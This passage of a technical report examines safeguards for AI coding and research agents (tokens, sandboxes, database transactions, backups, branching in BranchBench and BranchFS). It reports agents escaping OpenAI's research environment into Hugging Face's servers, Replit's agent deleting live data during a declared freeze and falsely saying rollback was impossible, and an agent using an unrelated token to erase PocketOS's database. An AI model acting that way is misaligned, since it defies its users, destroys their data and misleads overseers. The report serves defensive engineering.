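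The protection tokens offer also depends on the service that issues and checks them. At OpenAI, the agents eventually became able to create their own administrator tokens for the package service, so an expiry date would not have limited their access. When they rebuilt their message board in July, they used requests that required no login, so removing the shared credential could not stop them.

When many jobs share one credential, the service can't use it to identify which agent made a request, and an operator can't cancel one agent's access without cutting off the others. A separate token for each job solves both problems, but the runtime needs code that creates the token when the job starts and cancels it when the job ends. Narrow tokens and proxies that add secrets to requests are therefore ready to use with configuration and connecting code, at least for web services that offer suitable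 permissions. Judging whether a permitted request serves the user's task requires new software.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its server clusters and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

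OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, at first blocked all outbound connections from the research environment, and removed the package service from it. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model. In its August report, it describes a more permanent design:

- High-risk jobs run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. They have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored web content for specific tasks.
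- One set of network restrictions applies to the sandbox and another, independent set to the surrounding server cluster. Neither a job nor a compromised service should be able to change its own restrictions.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that agents can still contact.
- OpenAI's own models regularly attack the environment to check that the restrictions still work.

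Another model now monitors the agents' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this for all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate covers only detection, and in June staff received an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI is therefore also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run, and wants the most serious cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

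In late August, only some research jobs were running under the new controls, and others still needed upgrades. After the bypass on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a wider pause on using its most capable models with tools.

Most of the network controls in OpenAI's plan use known methods, such as firewalls, virtual machines and separate layers of restriction. The option to cut off the network is ready as shipped for agents that need no outside service. An allow-list is ready with configuration and connecting code, but the configuration has to cover every service on the list as well as the sandbox.

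## The Replit deletion: database transactions, permissions and backups

An agent that has to change a database needs a connection to it, so an egress allow-list can't protect the data from the agent. The database and the company that hosts it have to provide that protection. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted live data belonging to a customer of Replit, whose website lets people build and publish software by describing it to an agent.

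### What the agent did and what it got wrong

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software. He had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the app used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not expected. The agent could therefore change live records while it worked on the app.

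Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce it, so the agent kept the same database access.

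The agent then deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". Such replies, which Fortune (2025) reports as admissions, are weak evidence of what caused the deletion because a language model produced them on request.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll databases back. Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback did work. Fortune writes that he recovered the data manually, which may mean that he started the rollback himself.

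Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, had described the rollback function in May 2025, two months before the deletion. Each checkpoint covered the database as well as the code, and Replit could return the database to any moment within a set period, typically seven days. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that its wrong answer nearly prevented the recovery. Users therefore need a way to find and start a recovery without relying on the agent.

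### Replit's changes

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post on 20 July. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause. Replit began giving each app a development database separate from its production database, which holds the live data. It also improved its rollback function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze.

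Lemkin's eleven warnings didn't stop Replit's agent from changing the production database, but according to Replit's current documentation, the agent no longer has permission to do so. It reads live data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes and may be slightly out of date.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes, such as new or deleted columns, to the live database. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a changed copy of the database, and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user approves the changes without confirming that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in that column.

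The protection also covers only the production database that Replit manages. If a developer connects an app to a database hosted by another company, the agent's access depends on the password the developer supplies.

Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

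### PocketOS: a deletion that included the backups

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. Its developers were using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, a single call deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

With this call, the agent told Railway, the hosting company, to delete the volume, which is the virtual disk that held the database. The call didn't go through the database, so no transaction or database permission could have stopped it.

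The agent had found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that his company had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes, as quoted in The Daily WTF. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but he concedes that it didn't make the choice obvious.

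Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, so a user could cancel them, but its API, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. The agent's call also made the customer's backups appear unavailable.

Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, after first indicating that it couldn't. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the backups. The delay is a simple safeguard that works even when the agent has a valid token.

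Other customers may not recover all their data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test environment. The backups restored only part of the data.

### How a transaction can catch a wrong deletion

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, 12 of which are test accounts, and asks an agent to delete those 12. A column called `is_test` marks them, but the agent reverses the condition:

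`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE is_test = false`

The database deletes 9,988 real customers and keeps the 12 test accounts. It reports no error, because the statement is valid.

GoEx holds a transaction open so that the user can inspect the result. The code that connects the agent to the database can also make a first check automatically:

1. It sends `BEGIN` to open a transaction.
2. It runs the agent's statement, and the database answers `DELETE 9988`.
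3. It compares this number with 12, the number the user gave.
4. Because the numbers differ, it sends `ROLLBACK`.

All 10,000 accounts are still there, and no other user saw the deletion. The check takes a fraction of a second, and nobody has to read the agent's database commands (SQL).

The expected number should come from the user or from a query that somebody else wrote, not from the agent's own condition. If the agent counts the matching accounts in advance using the same mistaken condition, the expected number will be 9,988 and the check will pass.

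The count can also be correct even if the agent deleted the wrong rows. If it was meant to delete 12 test accounts but deletes 11 and one customer, the database still reports 12. In PostgreSQL, the code can add `RETURNING *` to the `DELETE` statement to get the deleted rows. A person can easily read 12 rows, so this works well for small deletions.

The agent also must not be able to commit the change itself. `COMMIT` is a SQL command, so an agent that can send any SQL can send it. The code has to reject such commands or give the agent a narrower tool. Replit's agent ran its own commands on the live database, so a transaction would have helped Lemkin only if other software had controlled the commit.

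### Locks during a review

While a transaction is open, anyone else who wants to change a row it has deleted has to wait.

The faulty statement locks 9,988 customer accounts while a person reviews it. If the agent had selected the right 12 accounts, probably nobody would have noticed the locks. But if the review takes ten minutes and customers try to make two account changes a second in total, 1,200 changes would be waiting by the end. Each one needs its own connection, and PostgreSQL allows 100 connections by default. In a simple app, the waiting changes would use them all in less than a minute, and then nobody could read the data either.

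The automatic check should therefore come first. It rejects the large deletion immediately, so a person only has to review small ones, which lock few rows. A developer can also set PostgreSQL's time limit for idle transactions to cancel the change if the reviewer doesn't answer. For longer reviews, the agent could work on a separate branch of the database.

### Commands that a rollback cannot undo

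PostgreSQL can roll back changes to a database's data and most changes to its structure. It can roll back `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table, and `TRUNCATE`, which empties one. It can't roll back `DROP DATABASE`, but it won't run that command inside a transaction, so code that always opens a transaction first blocks it.

MySQL, another widely used database, commits the open transaction whenever it receives a command that changes a table's structure. If the agent runs the faulty deletion and then adds a column to the same table before the code has checked the result, MySQL commits the deletion and the code can no longer roll it back.

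| Command | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| `DELETE` removes 9,988 rows | Change is pending | Change is pending |
| `ALTER TABLE` adds a column | Both changes are pending | MySQL commits the deletion, then adds the column |
| `ROLLBACK` | 10,000 rows, no new column | 12 rows and the new column |

MySQL accepts the final `ROLLBACK` without an error, even though there is nothing left to cancel. Code that doesn't account for this would report a successful rollback. The code therefore has to check each statement before the next one runs, and either reject commands that change the database's structure or save a copy of the data first. GoEx's option to hold a transaction open for review would probably have the same problem, since its package supports MySQL.

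### Recovering after the commit

After the commit, the data can only be restored from a backup, ideally with point-in-time recovery, which can return the database to its state at a chosen moment. The host keeps full copies of the database and a log of every change. To restore the state at 9:59, it loads the last full copy made before then and reapplies the logged changes up to 9:59.

Point-in-time recovery is older than coding agents. *Announcing Point-in-Time Recovery* (Numamoto, 2023) introduced it for the hosting company Render, which keeps seven days of history.

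Suppose the faulty deletion commits at 10:00 and 40 new customers register before a customer complains at 14:00. Returning the database to 9:59 restores the 9,988 accounts but removes the 40 new ones.

How a host restores data makes a big difference here. According to Replit's recovery page, its point-in-time recovery replaces the live data, and users can't return to the later state, so they would have to save the 40 new accounts first. Render restores the old state into a new database and leaves the live one alone. A developer can then copy the 9,988 missing accounts across and keep the 40 new ones. This takes some care, because a deleted customer may have registered again with the same email address.

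Recovery also depends on settings chosen before the accident. Replit turns on point-in-time recovery by default with seven days of history, but users can shorten that to six hours or turn it off. At the hosting company Aptible, point-in-time recovery works only if backups are on and the stored log covers the chosen moment.

A seven-day history doesn't help if nobody notices a mistake until the eighth day. Replit's optional daily backups can go back 28 days on some plans, but each restores the state at one moment of the day.

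Finally, the agent must not be able to delete the history or the backups. The PocketOS incident shows that a separate copy is not enough if the same token can delete both the database and the copy. Hosts can require a different login to delete backups, or delay the deletion. Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days, during which its support staff can restore it.

### What permissions can and cannot express

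A database role is an account with a set of permissions. An administrator can create a role for the agent that may read every table but delete rows only from `accounts`. This protects the invoices but not the 9,988 customers, because the agent needs permission to delete accounts for its task.

PostgreSQL's row-level security allows more precise permissions by applying a condition to each row. The administrator can let the agent delete an account only if `is_test` is true. With that rule, the faulty statement deletes nothing. The column must be accurate, and the agent must not be able to change it, or it could mark a customer's account as a test account and then delete it.

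An agent that builds an app from scratch often creates the database tables. In PostgreSQL, the role that creates a table owns it, so the agent owns these tables unless somebody has arranged for another role to own them. An owner can delete the whole table, and row-level security doesn't apply to owners by default.

An administrator could have enforced Lemkin's freeze by withdrawing write permission from the agent's database role and restoring it later, provided the live app used a different role. But ordinary permissions, like access tokens, can't take the user's request into account or express a limit such as "at most 12 deletions". They also apply to one operation at a time, so they don't ensure that the data remain consistent afterwards.

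### Integrity constraints

An integrity constraint is a rule about stored data that the database enforces. For example, a foreign key can require every invoice to refer to an existing account. If even one of the 9,988 customers has an invoice, PostgreSQL by default rejects the whole deletion, because a statement succeeds completely or not at all. Developers can instead set the foreign key to delete the invoices along with the accounts, which would make the accident worse.

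Databases directly support only a few types of constraint. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) points out that developers usually put other rules in the application. An agent that writes its own SQL often bypasses the application and its rules.

Kalumin and Deshpande tested whether models would follow such rules themselves. They used six:

- two requiring identifiers and names to be unique across three tables of content;
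- two requiring identifiers and email addresses to be unique across three tables of people;
- one limiting each instructor to five advisees;
- one giving everybody with the same role the same access profile.

For each of the six rules, the researchers described one change to the data and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL five times each. They did 60 trials without the rules in the prompt and 60 with all six. They read the SQL but didn't run it.

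| What the SQL did | Rules not stated | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Made the change without any check | 60 | 4 |
| Skipped a forbidden change without an error | 0 | 40 |
| Checked first and raised an error | 0 | 15 |
| No SQL returned | 0 | 1 |

The result without stated rules is less alarming than it looks, because a model can hardly guess that instructors may have only five advisees, and a well-designed database would at least enforce unique identifiers within each table. The other 60 trials are more informative.

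In 40 of them, the SQL silently skips a forbidden change. This usually keeps the data valid, but the database reports only that it changed zero rows, so an agent that doesn't check this number may tell the user it has finished the job.

Raising an error is clearer, but the check can still fail when several agents work at once. Suppose an instructor has four advisees and two agents check the count at the same moment. Each finds room for one more and adds one, so the instructor ends up with six.

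PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level, `SERIALIZABLE`, prevents this by cancelling one of the conflicting transactions, which the program then has to repeat. Only one of the 60 responses used it. Others locked whole tables (in one case, seven of the eight tables to insert a single row), which is safe but makes other transactions wait.

Stating the rules also made the SQL harder to review. For one of the identifier rules, the SQL's average length rose from 16 words to 153. The test is small and covers one database design, but it gives a good reason not to rely on the model to enforce these rules.

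The SQL standard has included a command for general rules, `CREATE ASSERTION`, since 1992. Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major database that supports it, Oracle 26ai, and that support has significant limits. In PostgreSQL, developers can write triggers, small programs that run whenever a table changes. A trigger that counts advisees can fail in the same way as the two agents unless its author adds the right locks. Developers can also copy the relevant values into an extra table, where an ordinary constraint can check them, but somebody has to keep that table up to date.

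Kalumin and Deshpande built a PostgreSQL extension that keeps compact lists of the values it needs to check. With 256 simultaneous clients, it was up to 2.41 times as fast as the best existing method that gave correct results. However, the prototype works only if every program calls its special functions. It doesn't block ordinary SQL that bypasses them, which an agent could write, so it isn't yet a usable safeguard against agents.

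### Data flow control

Integrity constraints apply to the data in a database, but not to where the data came from or where a query sends them. Ang and colleagues at Columbia University are developing rules for this, which they call data flow control. In their example, a tax agent copies receipts into a table of business expenses. The rules could require that:

- every expense comes from a real receipt;
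- the agent claims no more than half the cost of a meal;
- nobody sees an individual user's receipts, only totals for several users.

The first rule addresses another problem Lemkin had. Before the agent deleted the database, he had complained that it was making up data, according to Tom's Hardware.

A developer could put such rules in a prompt and ask a model to check each query. Ang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. The models received a simple rule, such as a limit on an average quantity, together with the query and the first 100 rows of its result. They took between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds and reached an F1 score of only 0.4.

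The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of violations found: F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). A perfect checker scores 1, and a checker that finds 40% of the violations, with 40% of its alarms correct, scores 0.4.

The alternative is to write the rule in a formal language and compile it into the query. The rule about meals looks like this:

`Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5 OR Receipts.category != 'Meal'`

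Before the query runs, a separate layer of software adds this condition to it. The database then checks the condition for each row it processes. If the agent tries to claim the full price of a dinner, the row violates the condition regardless of the agent's reason.

Ang and colleagues tested compiled rules on the database engines DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. The rules added almost no time to TPC-H queries. Another way to enforce them is to record the complete origin of every result, but this can make a query more than 10,000 times slower.

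The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it used only thirteen queries, and the first 100 rows may not have included the ones that broke the rule. Newer models may also do better. Still, a compiled rule has the advantage that an agent can't change its result by arguing.

Compiled rules also have limits. An agent could ask for a department's total travel costs, then for the same total without one employee. Both totals are permitted, but the difference between them reveals that employee's costs. The rules also stop applying when the data leave the database, for instance when a Python script processes them. They wouldn't have prevented the faulty deletion either, because it didn't send data anywhere.

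### How available each safeguard is

The grades below sort safeguards into those that developers have had for years, those they must switch on or build around the database, and those that common databases lack. The first two groups are ready to use with configuration and connecting code, while the third needs new software.

| Safeguard | Grade | Effect on the Replit deletion | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
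|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Long available, and Replit's default since the incident | Would have kept the agent away from live data | None, because the token covered the whole account |
| Transactions | Long available | None if the agent can commit | None, because the agent bypassed the database |
| Commit only after an outside check | Available but not the default | Could have stopped the deletion | None |
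| Restricted role or token | Available but not the default | Could have enforced the freeze | A narrower token would have prevented the deletion |
| Point-in-time recovery | Long available, but optional at some hosts | A similar rollback restored the data | Useful only if the history survives the loss of the disk |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | Available but not the default | Not needed | Railway's off-site copies made recovery possible |
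| Foreign keys and simple constraints | Long available | Could have blocked the deletion of linked records | None |
| Constraints across several tables | Missing from most databases | Little | None |
| Data flow rules | Missing | None on the deletion, but could have blocked some made-up data | None |

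## BranchBench: database branches under an agent's load

A runtime can hold a transaction open while somebody reviews an agent's change, but other users may have to wait for the locked rows. A branch avoids this by giving the agent its own version of the database while other users keep using the original. Several companies already sell databases with branches. Researchers at Columbia University tested six ways of branching with BranchBench, a benchmark they published in April 2026. None of the six could run all the workloads the researchers expect from agents.

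### Why an agent wants several versions

Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, describe an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer database:

1. The agent creates branch B1 from the live database and adds an empty column for the tier.
2. It creates B2 from B1 and fills the column, using each customer's past payments.
3. Its test queries show that almost all customers ended up in the lowest tier.
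4. It goes back to B1, creates B3 and fills the column again with different thresholds.
5. The tests pass, so the agent merges B3 into the live database and deletes the other branches.

Nobody has to write an undo, as GoEx's model did, because B1 still holds the state before the mistake.

Three branches are enough here, but some search methods need far more. Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of partial plans. It picks a promising one, extends it by one step, estimates how good the result is, and uses that estimate to decide where to continue. In another of the paper's examples, an agent decides which warehouse should ship each pending order. Each choice reduces a warehouse's stock, which limits later choices, so each partial plan needs its own version of the stock table.

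Such searches can help. Ang and colleagues cite an experiment in which tree search raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%. The starting rate was very low, so a stronger model might gain less.

Some evidence suggests that agents already branch databases more than people do. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that agents at the database host Neon created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people. They give no data, time period or method. The figures may compare totals, in which case they could be high simply because many of Neon's users are agents.

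According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), agents build 80% of databases and 97% of the environments for testing and developing them. Databricks bought Neon in 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that agents once created just 0.1% of new databases there. But these figures don't measure how many branches a single agent needs at once, which strongly affects BranchBench's results.

### Why savepoints are not enough

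Databases have long let clients try changes and undo them. A savepoint marks a point inside a transaction that the client can roll back to without cancelling the whole transaction. Nested transactions do much the same by placing one transaction inside another.

The loyalty agent could set a savepoint after adding the column, fill the column, return to the savepoint and fill it again. This works as long as the agent makes its attempts one after another and doesn't need the failed ones. But it can't compare the two sets of thresholds this way, because returning to the savepoint destroys the first set.

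Ang and colleagues give three reasons why transactions don't suit a longer search:

- Databases such as PostgreSQL keep old versions of rows for as long as an open transaction might need them. A transaction that stays open for hours stops the database from clearing them out.
- Savepoints aren't lasting, named versions. An agent can't leave one, work on another and return later, and the database has no way to merge one of several alternatives into the original.
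- An agent may want to compare physical changes, such as two different indexes (lookup structures that speed up queries). Each index then has to exist in its own version, but a transaction can only apply one, reverse it and apply the next.

Database researchers proposed sagas in 1987 for jobs too long for one transaction. A saga splits the job into short transactions, each with a compensating transaction that can undo it. But all of these transactions change the same version of the data.

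### What a branch copies and what it shares

The simplest branch is a full copy, which PostgreSQL can make with `CREATE DATABASE ... TEMPLATE`. Copying a large database for every attempt takes too much time and space, so the newer systems use some form of copy-on-write.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 accounts in 125 pages of 8 KB, with 80 accounts on each page. An agent creates a branch and changes one email address. In simplified form, the methods differ as follows:

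| Method | Systems | What the branch adds | What it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | PostgreSQL | All 125 pages | Nothing |
| Copy-on-write of storage blocks | Xata, TigerData, PostgreSQL 18's file clone | One block, which at 64 KB holds eight pages | The other 15 blocks |
| Reconstruction from the log | Neon | One log entry | All 125 pages |
| Content-addressed tree | Dolt | One leaf with 80 accounts, and a new root | The other 124 leaves |

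With block-level copy-on-write, the storage system underneath the database copies whole blocks because it does not track rows or pages. Changing one account therefore copies 640. A more serious problem is that each branch needs a newly started database server.

PostgreSQL 18's file clone works only on file systems that support it, because the file system does the copying. PostgreSQL also allows no connections to the original database while it makes the clone, so a company would have to disconnect its customers each time an agent branched the live database.

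Neon creates branches from the write-ahead log, the record of changes that hosts also use for point-in-time recovery. A branch starts at a position in this log, sharing the original's history up to that point and keeping its own log afterward. To read a changed page, Neon takes an older version and applies the later log entries. A long chain of entries can make the first read slow, and Neon has to keep old entries while any branch depends on them. Neon also gives each active branch its own database server.

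Dolt stores a table as a tree and identifies each part by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. The new email address changes the hash of one leaf. The root lists the hashes of all the leaves, so the root changes too. A branch is only a pointer to a root, so creating one takes very little work. Dolt can also compare two branches quickly by skipping any part whose hash is the same in both. Ang and colleagues found that Dolt was the only system with fully developed functions for comparing and merging branches.

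How much storage a branch saves depends on what the agent changes. If the agent fills a new column for all 10,000 accounts, every page changes and the branch can share little with the original database. The benchmark's software development workload does this repeatedly. Neon used 4.0 GB of extra storage for it and Dolt used 93.1 MB, although Neon completed only a quarter of the steps. Neon updates its storage figures once an hour, so Ang and colleagues treat them as a rough guide.

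### Five workloads

In BranchBench, each simulated agent repeats the same loop. It creates a branch from an existing one, connects to the new branch, changes the data or the table structure, runs queries to evaluate the result, and deletes the branch with a set probability. A program issues prepared commands without using a language model, so a run measures only the database.

The data describe a trading company with warehouses, customers and orders. The full version has five warehouses and a time limit of two hours for each workload:

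| Workload | Steps, each with a new branch | Branches deleted after their step | Steps Neon completed | Steps Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development: five agents change tables and test the result | 100 | 1 in 10 | 25 | 100 |
| Failure reproduction: one agent replays past changes to find the one that caused an error | 10 | All | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning: ten agents try out corrections | 200 | None | 26 | 200 |
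| Tree search: ten agents extend a shared tree of plans | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation: 1,000 random trials run at once | 1,000 | All | 348 | Unknown, because Dolt did not shut down properly |

TigerData completed only failure reproduction. It created branches slowly and had undocumented request limits. Xata completed nothing, partly because the company disabled the researchers' access during the tests. These two results are better evidence about young cloud services than about block-level copy-on-write.

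Ordinary PostgreSQL transactions completed failure reproduction and the simulation, which neither Neon nor Dolt could finish. In both workloads, the agent discards each attempt as soon as it has evaluated it, so it only needs a rollback. Transactions were also the fastest of the six methods at starting a new version. PostgreSQL's file clone completed both workloads too.

### Fast branches or fast reads

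To compare speeds, the researchers ran a smaller version that both Neon and Dolt could finish. Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and up to 1,500 times slower at switching to one. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. *Agentic Data Environments*, a later overview from the same laboratory, gives a range of 25 to 1,500 times for branch creation alone, but the benchmark paper reports creation and switching separately.

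The comparison isn't entirely fair to Neon. The researchers ran Dolt on their own rented server, but they couldn't get Neon's open-source version to work properly and used its cloud service instead. Every request to create a Neon branch therefore had to travel over the network and wait for the service to start a server. In a shorter workshop version of *BranchBench*, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) concede that this was not an "apples-to-apples deployment". They argue that the main effects are too large for the network to explain.

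That argument is convincing for reads, because Neon was faster despite the network delay, but weaker for branch creation and switching, where the delay adds to Neon's disadvantage. The factors of 25 and 1,500 therefore apply to Neon's cloud service. A copy of Neon on a company's own machines might do better, although it would still have to start a server for each branch.

### Why the tree search stopped

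The tree search shows how each system fails. Ten agents take 100 steps each. In every step, an agent creates a branch, changes stock quantities and runs a query that sums order amounts across two tables. The tree can be 25 levels deep at most.

Neon completed 33 steps, or about 3%. It was quick at first, but its cloud service allowed only 20 active branches. The workload deletes just one branch in ten, so Neon soon reached that limit. It then rejected new branches, and the benchmark counted each rejection as a failed step, so two more hours would hardly have helped.

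This limit is partly a business decision. According to an older copy of Neon's documentation, the default of 20 active servers protects customers against unintended use, and they can ask for more. The researchers reached the limit even on the most expensive plan. Neon limits stored branches separately, and one of its former plans allowed 5,000 per project. A search could therefore keep thousands of inactive branches, but it would have to wait for a server to start whenever it returned to one. Raising the limit would let the search continue, but it would mean running hundreds of servers for a single task.

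DoltgreSQL, the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt, completed 170 steps, or 17% of the total. It created branches without trouble but was very slow to evaluate them. If all ten agents were busy for the full two hours, each step took about seven minutes. At that pace, the full search would have taken almost 12 hours.

Dolt ran slowly because queries that read many rows or combine tables took far longer than on Neon, and because all its branches shared one server. In a separate test, Dolt's total read speed stopped rising at four branches, while Neon's grew almost in proportion to the number of branches.

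### The reply from Dolt's makers

Ang and colleagues attribute Dolt's slow reads to its tree, which they say grows as branches and changes accumulate. Their measurements only partly support this. When a single program read from one branch, adding more branches to the database did not slow its reads. Dolt was also faster than Neon at looking up single rows, and those lookups go through the same tree.

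DoltHub (2026), the company that makes Dolt, welcomed the benchmark and admitted there was "no good excuse" for a query that took about 4,000 times as long on Dolt as on Neon. It added that most of Dolt's slower queries take two to five times as long as on a comparable database.

Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traced two slow queries to faults that have little to do with branches. The first query selects a range of about 100 neighbouring orders. Dolt failed to use its index for this type of condition and searched all 150,000 orders each time. The second combines the stock and order tables, and Dolt chose an inefficient method for combining them.

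| Query | Dolt before the changes | Dolt after the changes | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of orders | 1,032 ms | 1.58 ms | 1.50 ms |
| Stock combined with orders | 44,473 ms | 3,983 ms | 215 ms |

The range query is now about as fast in Dolt as in PostgreSQL. The combined query is still around 18 times slower, partly because PostgreSQL spreads the work over several processor cores, which Dolt can't yet do.

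These are DoltHub's own figures, and they compare Dolt with plain PostgreSQL, not Neon. The company did not publish a new run of the tree search. The figure of 4,000 came from one version of Dolt in March 2026, and DoltHub's results still show that at least some of the gap was due to ordinary faults that a few changes could fix. The shared server is a more lasting limit, because ten agents will compete for it however well Dolt plans each query.

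DoltHub also objects to how the benchmark compares branches. Ang and colleagues conclude that no system can run one query across several branches, so their program queries each branch separately and combines the answers. DoltHub replies that Dolt can run such a query directly in SQL. This matters when choosing a database, but it can't explain the results, because no workload has more than two such comparisons and the tree search has none.

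Neon doesn't appear to have published a reply, and no independent team seems to have repeated the benchmark. DoltHub plans to add it to its regular tests.

### A search that most agents do not run

Ang and colleagues based the numbers of agents, branches and deletions in the five workloads on what they expect agents to do, not on records of real agents. In DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren’t Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), the same group concedes that today's production workloads "do not yet fully stress branchable databases", but it wants to find the breaking points before real agents reach them.

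Some settings are also harsher than the paper's examples. The loyalty agent deletes its spare branches once the tests pass, but the software development workload keeps nine out of ten branches. A company that deleted branches promptly could run more of that workload within Neon's limit.

Liu and colleagues offer some support for the forecast. In their experiments, letting a model make more attempts at a database question raised its success rate by 14% to 70%. But agents need branches only when they try out changes. These attempts only read data, so the agents could have made all of them on a single version of the database.

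Many of them will need very few branches. DoltHub (2026) quotes Andy Pavlo, a database researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describing agents that quickly test a change without affecting the live application. Such a test takes one branch, so Neon's slower branch creation hardly matters.

The workload closest to this is failure reproduction, in which one agent creates ten branches, one after another, and discards each. Five of the six methods completed it. The sixth was Xata, which had blocked the researchers' access.

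### Using a branch for a single trial

Suppose the runtime creates a branch and gives an agent a password that works only there. The agent should delete 12 test accounts but selects 9,988 customers instead. The row count reveals the mistake, as it would in a transaction, and the runtime deletes the branch. The review can take hours, and the agent can even commit its changes, because they disappear with the branch.

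A correct change takes more work because it still has to reach the live database. Dolt can merge the branch, but somebody has to decide what happens to a row that both the agent and a customer have changed. Neon has no merge, according to Ang and colleagues, so the runtime has to rerun the approved commands on the live data. It should rerun them in a transaction and repeat the check, since new accounts may have appeared during the review.

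BranchBench doesn't cover this stage. Its loop has no merge, and nobody else uses the database during a run. So the evidence that branches work for a single trial covers only creating, testing and discarding them.

The separate password matters as much as the branch. An agent that also has the live database's password, or a token that can delete any branch, could do as much damage as it could without a branch. DoltHub points out that Dolt has permissions for individual branches, whereas the competing products need separate access control. A branch of live data also contains real customer records, which the agent can read and pass on. The branch covers only the database, so files and running programs need their own versions.

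Database branches are ready for one agent that needs to try a change and possibly discard it, provided the developer configures them and writes the connecting code. That code has to create the branch, check the result, transfer an approved change and delete what is left. Even Neon's free plan allows enough branches for this, at ten per project.

### Searching through hundreds of versions

A search that has to keep hundreds of versions active needs new software. Neon would need a way to run branches without a separate server for each, and Dolt would need faster queries and a way to spread its branches over several machines. DoltHub's repairs also count as new software, because the company had to change the database itself and customers couldn't have fixed the problems by changing a setting.

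There are exceptions. Ordinary transactions are enough if the agent can discard each attempt immediately, as in the simulation. The workshop paper recommends Dolt if the agent needs many branches but only looks up or changes a few rows in each, and Neon if it needs a few branches with large queries.

The benchmark paper notes that a database could build branches from the row versions it already keeps for transactions, but that nobody seemed to have done so. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) presents a small database that works this way. Each branch starts from a point in time and includes everything committed before then, plus its own later changes. The database runs inside a web browser and holds all its data in memory, and users have to merge or delete their branches before they can save the database. Zhang has not tested it on BranchBench, so we don't yet know whether the method would work with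 a thousand branches of a company's data.

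## BranchFS: Git, file snapshots and process checkpoints

Most developers already use Git to keep versions of their source code. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system that gives each of an agent's attempts its own version of a project's files, including those that Git ignores. BranchFS does not save running programs, which need a process checkpoint.

### What Git records and what it leaves out

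If an agent commits to Git after each working step, a developer can compare the steps, go back to any of them, or keep one part of a change and reject the rest. Git can also merge the work of two agents and mark the lines where they conflict. GoEx already used Git to undo file operations.

A worktree is an extra folder that belongs to the same repository but has its own branch of the code. Three agents can each get a worktree and try a different fix without overwriting one another's files. A new worktree contains only committed files, so each agent has to install the project's packages again. The agents still share the rest of the computer, so if two of them start a test server on the same port, the second fails.

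Git does not record:

- ignored files, which usually include installed packages, build results and local password files;
- new files that nobody has added to Git yet;
- files outside the repository, such as settings in the user's home folder or software installed for the whole system;
- running processes and the contents of their memory.

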